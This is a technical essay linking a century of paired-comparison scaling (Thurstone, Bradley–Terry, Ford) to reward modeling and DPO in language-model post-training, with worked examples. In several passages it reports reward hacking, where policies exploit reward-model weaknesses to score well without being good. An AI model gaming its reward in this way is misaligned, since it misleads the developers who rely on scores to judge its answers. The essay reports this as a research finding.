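# What a century of paired-comparison scaling teaches about reward modeling

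## How reward models learn from comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that reads a question and an answer and outputs a single number scoring how good the answer is. Developers of AI chatbots use these scores in post-training, the stage in which a language model that has already learned to predict text learns to give useful answers. Nobody can write a formula for a clear explanation or a tactful reply, so developers have people read many thousands of pairs of answers and pick the better one in each. The reward model learns to give high scores to the sort of answer people picked, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

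In the 1920s, psychologists worked out how to turn choices between two items into positions on a scale. Statisticians and examination boards later took up the method and found that it can go wrong because judges differ, the order of presentation sways them, and some sets of comparisons cannot support a scale at all. Reward modeling took its central formula from this tradition. Which of the tradition's other findings does it use, and does ignoring the rest matter?

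### One comparison, step by step

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why bread rises. This question is the prompt, and the language model writes two answers. Answer A explains that yeast feeds on sugar in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide, which the stretchy dough traps. Answer B only mentions yeast. A rater, who can be a person or another language model, reads both and picks A as the better one. That choice is a paired comparison. If the rater had instead seen only A and given it 4 out of 5, the result would have been a rating.

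The reward model is usually a language model too, with a small extra layer that puts out a single number in place of the next word. Say it gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. To connect these numbers with the rater's choice, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the probability of preferring A depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

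The right-hand side is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A difference of 0.8 gives a probability of 0.69. Training then needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the prediction fitted the choice. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives the standard one, minus the logarithm of the probability of what the rater actually chose:

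$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

The loss here is 0.37, and it would have been 1.17 if the rater had picked B. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all the comparisons, which pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down. The size of the push equals the probability the model had assigned to the opposite choice, so it is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 0.69 if the rater picks B. Surprising choices therefore move the scores most, which helps when the reward model is wrong but does harm when the rater wasn't paying attention.

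The formula assumes that each answer has a position, called its scale value, on an underlying scale of quality. The choices reveal this value imperfectly, and the reward model's score is an estimate of it. Under the formula, the difference between two answers' scale values is the natural logarithm of the odds that one is preferred to the other, measured in logits. Probabilities of 0.69 for A and 0.31 for B give odds of about 2.2 to 1, and the logarithm of 2.2 is about 0.8, so A is 0.8 logits above B, which matches the difference in their scores. A gap of one logit corresponds to a 73% chance of preferring the better answer, and a gap of two logits to 88%.

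The zero point of the scale, however, is arbitrary. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would predict the same choice as scores of 1.2 and 0.4. And because raters normally compare two answers to the same prompt, their choices alone are not enough to tell whether an answer about bread that scores 1.2 is better or worse than an answer about tax law with the same score.

### What training does with the score

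The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n. The language model writes n answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the developer keeps the top one, either to show to a user or to use as an example in further training. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's engineers built chat data for one of their open models this way, sampling several responses for each turn of a conversation and having a reward model select the best. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) scored eight answers per prompt with a public Bradley–Terry reward model and kept the best and the worst, so that each prompt yielded an artificial comparison. It then trained on these pairs with variants of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model to them.

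Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses the score to change the language model, which practitioners call the policy. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and another network, the value function, predicts the score. If the bread answer scores 1.2 and the prediction was 0.7, the answer has an advantage of 0.5, and the training step makes its words slightly more probable, whereas a negative advantage would make them less probable. PPO also limits how much any one step can gain by shifting those probabilities, which keeps the changes stable, according to *VRM* (2026). The usual recipe, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches, adds a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the original model.

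Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use the value function. The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. If four answers score 1.2, 0.4, 0.9 and −0.5, the average is 0.5 and their advantages are 0.7, −0.1, 0.4 and −1.0. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, defines the advantage this way; the original version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA used 128 prompts per step, with 16 answers to each.

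The same error in the scores can affect these methods differently. If the reward model scores every answer about bread half a point too high, best-of-n picks the same answer as before, and GRPO's subtraction removes the extra half point. In PPO, the value function can learn to predict the extra half point, but the error adds noise until it does. If the reward model instead doubles every gap between answers, best-of-n still picks the same answer, but in PPO the score counts twice as much relative to the penalty for drifting. An error that favors one answer over another to the same prompt, such as a bonus for length, can affect all three methods.

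Searching for answers with high scores also favors answers whose scores are too high. Suppose eight answers are equally good, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of half a logit. The highest score will then overstate that answer's quality by about 0.7 logits on average. PPO and GRPO add another difficulty because the policy keeps changing. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) points out that the policy moves step by step toward answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the reward model has to extrapolate.

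### Where the judgments come from in 2026

Reward data has three sources: human comparisons, human ratings, and LLM judges, which are language models working as raters.

Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, observes that almost everyone trains on pairwise choices, reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", and keeps ratings as supplementary data. Raters for Anthropic's early Claude models marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from much better to much worse, but the standard loss uses only which response they preferred and discards how strongly. Meta used the strength of preference in Llama 2 by requiring a wider score gap where raters had seen a bigger difference. According to Lambert, it dropped this term in Llama 3 after the improvement shrank at larger scale. Both kinds of human judgment are expensive. Lambert puts a typical data contract at around half a million dollars,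 with much of the first batches thrown out.

LLM judges now do much of the direct scoring. A judge receives the same material as a human rater would (instructions, the prompt and one or more answers) and usually writes an analysis before giving its verdict. A generative reward model is a language model trained for this job. It often works from a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria. The judge assesses each criterion separately, and a program combines the results into one score. Rubrics extend training to open-ended tasks, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that they depend heavily on the quality of the judge.

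The Chinese company DeepSeek has gone furthest in this direction. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company used no conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to check. Instead, the language model being trained also judges the answers, guided by rubrics and what the report calls a minimal set of human annotations. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), StepFun, another Chinese company, has a judge compare each answer with a fixed reference answer. StepFun then converts the judge's confidence into a win rate using the Bradley–Terry formula of 1952, even though no person makes the comparison.

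Such systems still use human comparisons, but now to train the judge. NVIDIA's judge for *Nemotron 3 Nano* learned from HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, along with votes from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and some synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a judge trained on the same data. It goes through every pair of answers sampled for a prompt, scores each answer for helpfulness and ranks the answers. Any habit of the human raters can therefore still reach the policy through the judge.

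Whether trained judges are better than conventional reward models depends on the test. *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites several studies in which trained judges generalized better than Bradley–Terry models and reduced reward hacking, the tendency of a policy to find answers that score well without being good. Lambert writes that they tend to score lower than conventional models on reward-model benchmarks. Both can be true, because these benchmarks usually measure pair accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. A model can do well on a fixed set of pairs and still be exploited by a policy trained against it. Z.ai's engineers use both kinds of model. *GLM-5* reports that conventional models score more consistently, while generative ones are harder for a policy to exploit.

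Developers have largely stopped asking raters to judge answers that a program can check, such as math answers with a known solution or code with tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, advises making tasks checkable whenever possible and reserving learned rewards for qualities such as open-ended helpfulness. The big open models follow this division. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes one large stage of training on verifiable rewards, across fields from software engineering to web search, and a separate specialist chat model that learned from a judge comparing pairs of answers.

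The line between checking an answer and judging it is blurry. Many correct answers can be written in several equivalent ways, and a proof has no single right text, which is why *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls rule-based rewards hard to design. StepFun uses language models to verify answers in science and math, and found that they beat a rule-based math checker by 2.0% on average. Some rewards described as "verifiable" are therefore an LLM judge's opinion. Developers occasionally state the proportions they use. For a model that predicts how software environments respond to an agent, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) combined a judge's ratings on five criteria with a rule-based check at a ratio of nine to one. That kind of model is unusual, however, and all of these recipes come from developers who release their model weights,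 so the mix at closed laboratories may be quite different.

### The score as a measurement

Psychometrics is the science of measuring what nobody can observe directly, such as ability, attitude or the perceived quality of an essay, from people's responses. Psychometricians distinguish the construct, which they want to measure, from the indicator, which is the response they can record. In the bread example, the construct is helpfulness and the indicator is the rater's pick. The 1.2 is inferred from choices that could have come out differently. The same rater might pick B tomorrow, and a colleague who takes "helpful" to mean "brief" might pick B every time. A reward score is therefore an estimate with some error, like an exam mark.

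Those two cases need different remedies. Collecting more comparisons averages out the random error from a rater who wavers, but it doesn't remove the systematic error from raters who share a misreading of the instructions. It only makes the estimate of the wrong score more precise. Checking whether each rater's answers are consistent won't expose the misreading either, because these raters apply it consistently.

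In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) set out three assumptions that RLHF makes about its raters: that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining raters who disagree recovers the truth. They accept this as a fair approximation where one answer is plainly better, but doubt it for questions of value, where people may make up an opinion on the spot. Using two public datasets, they showed that raters' inconsistency leaned in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Where the verdict flipped, the label depended on which raters the builder kept, although the flip does not show which majority was right. A reward model trained on such labels also depends on that choice.

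*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) found that research on reward models and research on automatic evaluation metrics, which also score model outputs, have developed mostly separately and run into the same problems. Psychometrics is less closely related to reward modeling than evaluation metrics are, so reward-model researchers may be even less likely to have learned from it.

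The neglect may still do little harm. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues that post-training tolerates erroneous rewards. But *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that in NVIDIA's chat training, policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model as they grew larger and more capable, especially when the reward model was smaller than the policy. The kind of error probably explains much of the difference. Random mistakes largely cancel over many thousands of answers, but a policy can learn to exploit systematic ones.

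## Thurstone's law of comparative judgment (1927)

In 1927 Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, used the inconsistency of people's choices to build a scale. If everyone preferred answer A to answer B every time, the choices would show that A was better but not by how much. If A wins 55% of the time, the two are probably close, and if it wins 95% of the time, they are probably far apart. Thurstone worked out how to turn such percentages into distances, and what has to be true of the judgments for the distances to be right.

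### One object, many impressions

In *Psychophysical Analysis*, Thurstone assumed that the same object can make different impressions on different occasions. Someone who looks at a handwriting specimen twice may see a little more excellence in it the second time. Thurstone called each impression a discriminal process, a name chosen to leave open whether the process was mental or physiological. The impressions of one specimen cluster around a most common value, which is the specimen's scale value. The standard deviation of those impressions is the specimen's discriminal dispersion, or spread. Thurstone expected a beautiful but unusual hand, or one in German script, to have a larger spread than an ordinary one.

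In a comparison, the judge has an impression of each specimen and picks whichever looks better at that moment. The worse specimen therefore wins some of the time. Over many comparisons, the difference between the two impressions varies around the true gap between the scale values, and the percentage of choices shows how many standard deviations that gap is from zero. This number is the normal deviate. It is 0 when the choices split evenly, 0.71 when one specimen wins 76% of the time and 1 when it wins 84% of the time. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, put the pieces together:

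$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the scale values, $x_{12}$ is the normal deviate, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the spreads, and $r$ is the correlation between the two impressions. The last term is twice their covariance. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the impressions, so multiplying $x_{12}$ by it converts the gap from standard deviations to scale units.

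### The five cases

The full law has too many unknowns to solve. Comparing n objects in every pair gives n(n − 1)/2 percentages, and if each pair had its own correlation, there would be as many unknown correlations alone as percentages. Thurstone therefore described five cases, which add assumptions to make the equation easier to solve.

In Case I, one person judges every pair many times, and the correlation is the same for all pairs. One object serves as the zero point and its spread as the unit. This requires at least five objects, which give ten percentages for nine unknowns. Case II uses the same equation for a group of people who each judge every pair once. The spread now includes disagreement between people as well as variation in each person's own judgments, and the impressions must be normally distributed across the group. Thurstone thought this was a safe assumption unless the group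 was "split in some curious way with prejudices," as raters of political answers could easily be.

Case III assumes the correlation is zero. Thurstone noted that it could be positive, because a judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, or negative, because a very fine specimen can make its neighbor look worse by contrast. He expected the contrast effect to be slight for complex objects such as handwriting.

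The correlation may be a bigger problem for AI answers. Suppose answer B is a copy of answer A with one wrong figure in it. A rater's opinion of the style affects the impressions of both answers, so the impressions are correlated. If the correlation is 0.75 and the spreads are equal, a true gap of half a standard deviation means A wins 76% of the time, compared with 64% if the impressions were uncorrelated. Anyone who assumes zero correlation will then estimate the gap at twice its real size. Estimates from datasets that mix lightly edited pairs with independently written ones could therefore overstate how much small edits lower quality.

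Case IV assumes that the spreads differ only moderately, so $(\sigma_1 + \sigma_2)/\sqrt{2}$ can replace the square root. This makes the equation linear, which was a great convenience when people did the arithmetic by hand, and Thurstone expected this version to be the most useful. Even if one object has twice the spread of the other, the approximation understates the gap between them by only about 5%.

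Case V assumes that all the spreads are equal. With that common spread as the unit, the law shrinks to

$$S_1 - S_2 = 1.41\,x_{12}$$

Suppose answer A beats answer B in 76% of comparisons and B beats answer C in 69%. The corresponding normal deviates are 0.71 and 0.50. Multiplying them by 1.41 puts A 1.0 units above B and B 0.7 units above C, so A should be 1.7 units above C. Dividing 1.7 by 1.41 gives a normal deviate of 1.20, so A should beat C about 88.5% of the time. This prediction requires no comparisons between A and C, but if direct comparisons gave a very different result, that would show that an assumption had failed.

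Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling" and wrote that its assumption of equal spreads "should not be made without experimental test." Case V nevertheless became the standard version.

### When spreads differ

Before Thurstone, scale builders followed the rule that differences people notice equally often are equal. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (Thurstone, 1927) showed that the rule can fail when perceived quality varies more for some items than for others. Thurstone imagined three handwriting specimens, each with a spread in perceived quality one and a half times that of the one before. The second beats the first 71% of the time and the third beats the second equally often, but the gap between the second and third is one and a half times the gap between the first and second. (The paper prints this ratio upside down.) Thurstone thought equal spreads were reasonable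 for identical-looking weights but unlikely for English compositions, which are much closer to what reward models score.

If answer C has twice the spread of B, and B is truly one unit better, the standard deviation of the difference is the square root of 1 + 4, or 2.24. B then wins 67% of the time instead of 76%. Case V converts 67% into a gap of 0.63, which understates the true difference in quality by more than a third because people disagree more about C.

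The error also affects other predictions. In the earlier example, C's large spread would mean that B's 69% win rate over C reflects a true gap of 1.1 units instead of 0.7. But that spread also makes A's comparison with C less predictable, so A would beat C only 83% of the time, compared with the 88.5% predicted from the same two win rates by assuming equal spreads.

Thurstone tested the assumption on real judgments a few years later. *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* reports a survey of 250 Chicago high-school pupils, who chose which group they would rather associate with in each of the 78 pairs formed from 13 nationalities or races. Case V reproduced the observed proportions with an average error of 0.0355, and Case III, which let the spreads differ, reduced it to 0.0249. The pupils' attitudes varied most toward Jews, the group for which Case V also had its largest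 average error, 0.058. Case III would fit somewhat better in any case because it has more free parameters, and Thurstone admitted that its estimates of the individual spreads were rough. But with 250 pupils, sampling error alone would produce an average error of about 0.02, which could account for most of the error that remained under Case III.

The usual Case V calculation converts each percentage into a normal deviate and averages the deviates for each object. In *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons* (1951), the Harvard statistician Frederick Mosteller proved that these averages are the least-squares solution, meaning that they minimize the sum of squared differences between the observed and fitted deviates. He also showed that the correlations need not be zero, as long as they are equal. A shared correlation makes every difference less variable by the same factor, which only changes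 the unit. Case V therefore still works when a judge is generous to every object, but not when the data mix lightly edited pairs with independent ones, because their correlations differ.

The calculation fails when one object always wins, because the normal deviate of 100% is infinite. Researchers usually left out deviates above about 2. Preference datasets often have only one judgment per pair, so every percentage is 0 or 100. Reward models avoid this problem because they are trained to maximize the probability of the individual choices, and the network pools information from similar answers.

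Mosteller's second paper under the same title examined what happens when one object has an unusual spread and the researcher uses Case V anyway. Only that object is misplaced, and the others are properly spaced. Suppose four answers have true values of 1.2, 1, 0 and −1, and only the best one has twice the usual spread. With error-free percentages, Case V puts them at 0.57, 0.72, −0.19 and −1.10. The three ordinary answers remain evenly spaced, 0.91 apart, but the best answer drops to second place, even though it would win 54% of direct comparisons with the answer now above it.

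An unusually large spread pulls an answer toward the middle of the scale, so a good contested answer scores too low and a bad one too high. An answer already near the middle hardly moves, but its unusual spread is also hard to detect. Mosteller warned in the third paper that his test of whether the data fit Case V would probably miss it.

### Contested answers and close ones

The standard reward model is a version of Case V. The Bradley–Terry formula replaces the normal curve with the logistic one, which makes little difference. It predicts from the win rates of 76% and 69% that A beats C 87.6% of the time, while Thurstone's formula predicts 88.5%. Like Case V, it assumes that impressions of each answer vary by the same amount.

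As a result, a reward model can't distinguish a pair of nearly equal answers from a pair in which one answer is contested. Consider two pairs in which the better answer wins 67% of the votes. In one pair, everyone sees a small difference. In the other, the better answer is a full unit ahead, but the other answer delights some raters and annoys others. The standard loss pushes the reward gap toward 0.72 logits in both cases. That gap is right for predicting how often people will choose one answer over the other, but wrong for measuring the difference in quality, predicting how the contested answer will do against a third, or avoiding answers that annoy a large minority.

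Gaussian reward models drop the equal-spread assumption. The network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each answer, and computes the probability of a choice from Thurstone's law with zero correlation. This is Case III with a neural network supplying the scale values and spreads.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, proved that comparisons cannot detect two changes to such a model: shifting the zero point, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. For example, a gap of 1 between means with standard deviations of 1 and 2 predicts the same choices as a gap of 10 with standard deviations of 10 and 20.

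Thurstone had already dealt with the missing zero and unit by choosing one object as the zero and its spread as the unit. Changing the zero or unit doesn't alter which answer has the larger spread, and with at least four objects and every pair compared, comparisons can in principle recover the relative spreads. Preference datasets rarely allow this, since many prompts have only two answers, which give only one percentage. A vote of 67% could come from equal spreads and a gap of 0.63, or from one answer having twice the other's spread and a gap of 1. The network has to predict which is the case from its training on other prompts. The shortage of comparisons per prompt may therefore be a bigger obstacle than the missing zero and unit.

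### Fixing the scale with two anchors

Fang and colleagues add information about single answers. They assume two fixed thresholds on the quality scale, which one can think of as "acceptable" and "excellent," and label each answer by whether it reaches each of them. If $q_1$ is the probability that the impression of an answer exceeds the lower threshold $\tau_1$, and $q_2$ the probability that it exceeds the upper threshold $\tau_2$, their normal deviates $z_1$ and $z_2$ satisfy two equations:

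$$r - \tau_1 = s z_1, \qquad r - \tau_2 = s z_2$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the spread, and putting the spread back gives the mean:

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1$$

If the thresholds for "acceptable" and "excellent" are 0 and 1, an answer that 84% of raters find acceptable and 50% find excellent has normal deviates of 1 and 0, so its mean is 1 and its spread is 1. An answer that only 69% find acceptable but 50% find excellent also has a mean of 1, but its spread is 2. Raters comparing the two answers directly would split evenly, which would not reveal the difference in spread.

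Fang and colleagues trained their model on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, four datasets in which several raters had judged each pair. In PersonalLLM, the raters are ten reward models. The training target was the share of votes for each answer. They discarded pairs whose votes split evenly, which removed some of the most contested cases. They compared their model with a Gaussian model that had no anchors and with two Bradley–Terry models, one trained on vote shares and the other on majority verdicts.

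The anchor labels came from a public Skywork reward model and two LLM judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table shows pair accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, for the smallest network, with one billion parameters.

| Training data | Bradley–Terry, vote shares | Bradley–Terry, majority | Gaussian, no anchors | Skywork anchors | V4-Pro anchors | V4-Flash anchors |
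|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 58.6% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 68.6% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 70.3% |

Skywork anchors gave the best or joint-best result on all four datasets, but their margin over the best unanchored model was large only on MultiPref, where two of the unanchored models did worse than chance. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the small anchored models never beat the best unanchored one by more than 1.2 points. The pattern was similar for models with eight billion parameters, where the best anchored model beat the best unanchored one by 4.8 points on MultiPref and 0.6 on HelpSteer2.

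Letting the spread vary did not reliably help by itself. Without anchors, the Gaussian model did worse than the vote-share Bradley–Terry model on three of four datasets at the small size, but better on both reported datasets at eight billion parameters.

The anchors also helped when the scores guided a language model. Fang and colleagues used reward models trained on MultiPref for best-of-n selection and for PPO, then scored the resulting answers with a separate, larger reward model. The anchored models did best at selection. Under PPO they held up throughout training, while the unanchored Gaussian model and the majority-vote model soon led to reward hacking. Subtracting a multiple of the spread from the mean before choosing an answer also improved selection. That would make sense if a large spread is a warning sign, but the answers were scored by another reward model, so nobody knows whether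 people would have agreed.

A simpler possible explanation for all of these gains is that the anchor labels supplied extra information. The Skywork model that supplied the best anchors scores 93.1% on RewardBench, far above any model in the table. Its labels mark the answers it scores in its top and bottom quarters, and this information would probably improve an ordinary reward model too. None of the comparison models received these labels. Training a Bradley–Terry model with the same labels would have separated the benefit of a varying spread from the benefit of learning from a stronger model.

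Some evidence points against pure copying. A three-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer3 with V4-Flash anchors reached 83.8%, compared with 81.7% for V4-Flash itself and 79.4% for the Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares. But combining two imperfect sources often beats either one, even when the model has no separate output for spread.

A more basic problem is that the anchor labels contain no disagreement. The proof needs the probability that an answer exceeds each threshold when impressions vary. In the simulations, Fang and colleagues drew the labels from varying impressions, and the model recovered the true spreads well. With the real data, they took one score per answer from the outside model and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles, so each answer's labels are fixed. The spread the network learns from these labels mostly reflects how hard the Skywork score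 is to predict, rather than how much people disagree. The votes on pairs do contain real disagreement, but they provide too little information to determine the spread.

Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, encountered a similar difficulty with a different method. They fitted a distribution of rewards around an existing reward model's scores, after removing the roughly 25% of pairs on which that model disagreed with the human label. Their method improved benchmark results, but contested answers are probably overrepresented among the pairs they removed.

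Developers could find out whether unequal spread matters by collecting anchor labels from people. Fifty raters could sort each of a hundred answers into three bands (unacceptable, acceptable and excellent), which takes 5,000 quick labels. If the raters roughly agree on what the bands mean, the labels would show whether spreads differ across answers by more than chance. The estimate for any single answer would be imprecise. If the true shares are 69% and 50%, sampling error in the 69% alone would put the estimated spread anywhere from about 1.4 to 3.1. If spreads do differ across answers, the next step is to train a Gaussian model and an equal-spread model on the same human labels. The case for checking is strong, since the distortion follows from arithmetic and Thurstone found it in real judgments, but the evidence that correcting it produces better language models is still weak.

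### The unit of the scale and DPO

Even if all spreads are equal, the unit of the scale depends on the raters. Thurstone later called the unit "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*, because it is the variability of the judgments themselves. No one can observe that variability directly for a single object because, as Thurstone explained in *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, every judgment combines the errors from at least two impressions.

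Suppose tired raters' judgments have twice the standard deviation of rested raters' judgments. An answer that rested raters prefer to another 76% of the time will then win only 64% of the time with tired raters. A reward model trained on the tired raters' choices will score the two answers about half as far apart, although neither answer has changed. In PPO, this halves the reward's weight relative to the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

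In DPO, which does without a separate reward model, this effect is harder to see. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows where the unit goes. Let λ be the strength of the penalty for drifting, and let Δ be how much training has widened the gap in log-probability between the preferred and the rejected answer. For the policy that best balances reward and penalty, the reward gap between the two answers equals λΔ. If the raters' noise has scale s, the probability of the observed choice is the logistic function of λΔ/s. DPO combines the two constants into a single setting, β = λ/s:

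$$P(\text{preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

β depends on both the penalty and the noise scale, though practitioners usually treat it as the strength of the penalty alone. A penalty of 0.1 with a noise scale of 1 gives the same β as a penalty of 0.2 with a noise scale of 2, and the two cases can't be distinguished from any amount of preference data. If β is 0.1 and raters prefer one answer 69% of the time, the log-odds are 0.8 and the loss for that pair is lowest when Δ is 8. If more careful raters prefer the same answer 88% of the time, the log-odds are 2 and the best Δ is 20. The cleaner labels let the policy move much further from the original model, even though β is unchanged.

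β also multiplies the size of each training step. At the start of training, when Δ is zero, the slope of the loss is exactly β/2. Kruzhilov confirmed this on a four-billion-parameter model, where the initial gradient divided by β stayed constant to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of β. A smaller β should let the policy drift further, but with a fixed learning rate the policy hardly moved at the smallest values. Drift per token, measured as the divergence between the new and original models' probabilities, was highest at a β of 0.002, at 0.83, and fell to 0.54 at 0.01.

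The problem was not visible in the loss curves. Two runs with different settings of β and the learning rate had nearly identical validation losses, but one had drifted about three times as far as the other, and their win rates on a chat benchmark differed by about 14 percentage points.

Kruzhilov divides the loss by β and subtracts a constant so that β no longer changes the size of the training steps. This leaves the best policy unchanged and makes losses easier to compare between runs. The change takes a few lines of code. It did not produce better models than ordinary DPO with a matching learning rate, and Kruzhilov does not claim that it should. It also does not separate the penalty from the noise, since only their ratio affects the choices.

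Developers who use DPO should therefore retune β whenever they change the source of their labels, for example from single raters to majority votes or from people to an LLM judge, and should monitor drift directly instead of relying on the loss. This takes a few short training runs. It follows from algebra that β mixes the penalty with the noise, but the evidence on step size comes from models of up to four billion parameters, trained by updating only a small set of added weights. Adaptive optimizers, which rescale the steps automatically, hide much of the step-size effect unless β is very small.

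## The Bradley–Terry model and the designs it needs (1952)

Thurstone's law starts from a judge's impressions, but the formula in today's reward models came from the problem of ranking chess players fairly when some have faced stronger opponents than others. The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo derived it in 1929, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry did so independently in 1952. Their model is easy to fit only if the comparisons link the items in the right way, and those in reward data almost never do.

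### Strengths and odds

Zermelo gave each player a positive number, the playing strength, and let the strengths set the odds. A player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times out of four. For two answers with strengths $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$,

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B}$$

Reward models use the same formula with the strengths on a logarithmic scale. Lambert shows that writing each strength as $e^r$, where $r$ is the score, turns the fraction into the logistic function of the difference in scores. The two bread answers, with scores of 1.2 and 0.4, have strengths of 3.32 and 1.49, and $3.32 / (3.32 + 1.49)$ gives the same 0.69 as before.

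Zermelo used maximum likelihood, choosing the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Newman (2022) describes the procedure in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*. It starts with any positive guesses for the strengths, then repeatedly replaces each player's strength with their number of wins divided by a sum over the games they played. Each game adds 1 divided by the combined strengths of the two players. Strong opponents make these terms smaller, so a player who faced them gets a higher strength for the same number of wins. Once the strengths stop changing, each player's expected number of wins equals the actual number.

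*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects the arguments for choosing this formula over others. One, from 1955, requires that the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. For the earlier win rates of 76% and 69%, the odds are 3.17 and 2.23, and their product, 7.05, gives the 87.6% predicted for A against C. Only the Bradley–Terry model has this property for every set of three items.

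The psychologist Duncan Luce reached the model in 1959 from choices among any number of options. Luce's choice axiom holds that removing an option leaves the ratio between the other options' probabilities unchanged. If raters shown three answers pick A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, then without C they should pick A 50/80 of the time, or 62.5%. In general, the probability of choosing $i$ from a smaller set $S$ is

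$$P_S(i) = \frac{P_T(i)}{\sum_{k \in S} P_T(k)}$$

where $T$ is the full set. Taking $P_T(i)$ as the strength of $i$ and letting $S$ contain only two items gives the Bradley–Terry formula. Psychologists soon found choices that break the axiom, but it makes plain what the formula assumes: the other answers on offer do not matter.

Thurstone's approach also leads to the Bradley–Terry formula if the impressions follow a different distribution. If each impression is the average of many small stimuli, it follows a normal curve, which gives Thurstone's law. If it is instead the strongest of those stimuli, it usually follows a skewed curve called the Gumbel distribution. The difference between two such impressions is logistic, which gives the Bradley–Terry formula.

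The two theories of the mind make nearly the same predictions. *Origin of the Scaling Constant d = 1.7 in Item Response Theory* (Camilli, 1994) recounts a 1952 derivation showing that the logistic and normal curves match best when one logistic unit corresponds to 1/1.702 of a normal deviate. At that scale, the curves differ by at most one percentage point. Hamilton and colleagues note that the fitted models are usually very similar too.

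The two curves differ more, in relative terms, in the tails. When the weaker answer has a 2% chance under the normal curve, it has about a 3% chance under the logistic curve. At three standard deviations, the chances are 0.13% and 0.60%. Mislabeled pairs therefore affect a logistic fit less. When the lower-scored answer is chosen, the gradient of the standard loss with respect to the score gap never exceeds 1 in size, while under the normal curve it would keep growing with the gap.

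### Ford's condition

As in Case V, an item that wins every comparison gets no finite score, because a higher strength always makes that record more probable. In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford Jr. showed that all the estimates are finite and unique exactly when, however the items are divided into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten one in the other. This is equivalent to having a chain of wins from every item to every other.

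A connected design, in which comparisons link all the items, is therefore not enough. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that nobody can check Ford's condition until the results are in. An answer with an 88% chance of winning each comparison will still be undefeated after five about half the time.

Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give a small design for which those estimates don't exist. Suppose the items are answers. Raters compare A with B twice, and each wins once. They also compare C with D twice, with the same result. A then beats C in the only comparison between the two pairs. Every answer has won and lost at least once, and the comparisons link all four, but neither C nor D has ever beaten A or B.

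If A and B share one score and C and D share another, the probability of all five results is 3.1% when the two scores are equal, 5.5% when A and B's score is 2 logits higher, and 6.2% when it is 5 logits higher. The probability keeps rising toward 6.25% as the gap widens but never reaches it, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. The model then predicts that B will beat D every time, although nobody has compared them.

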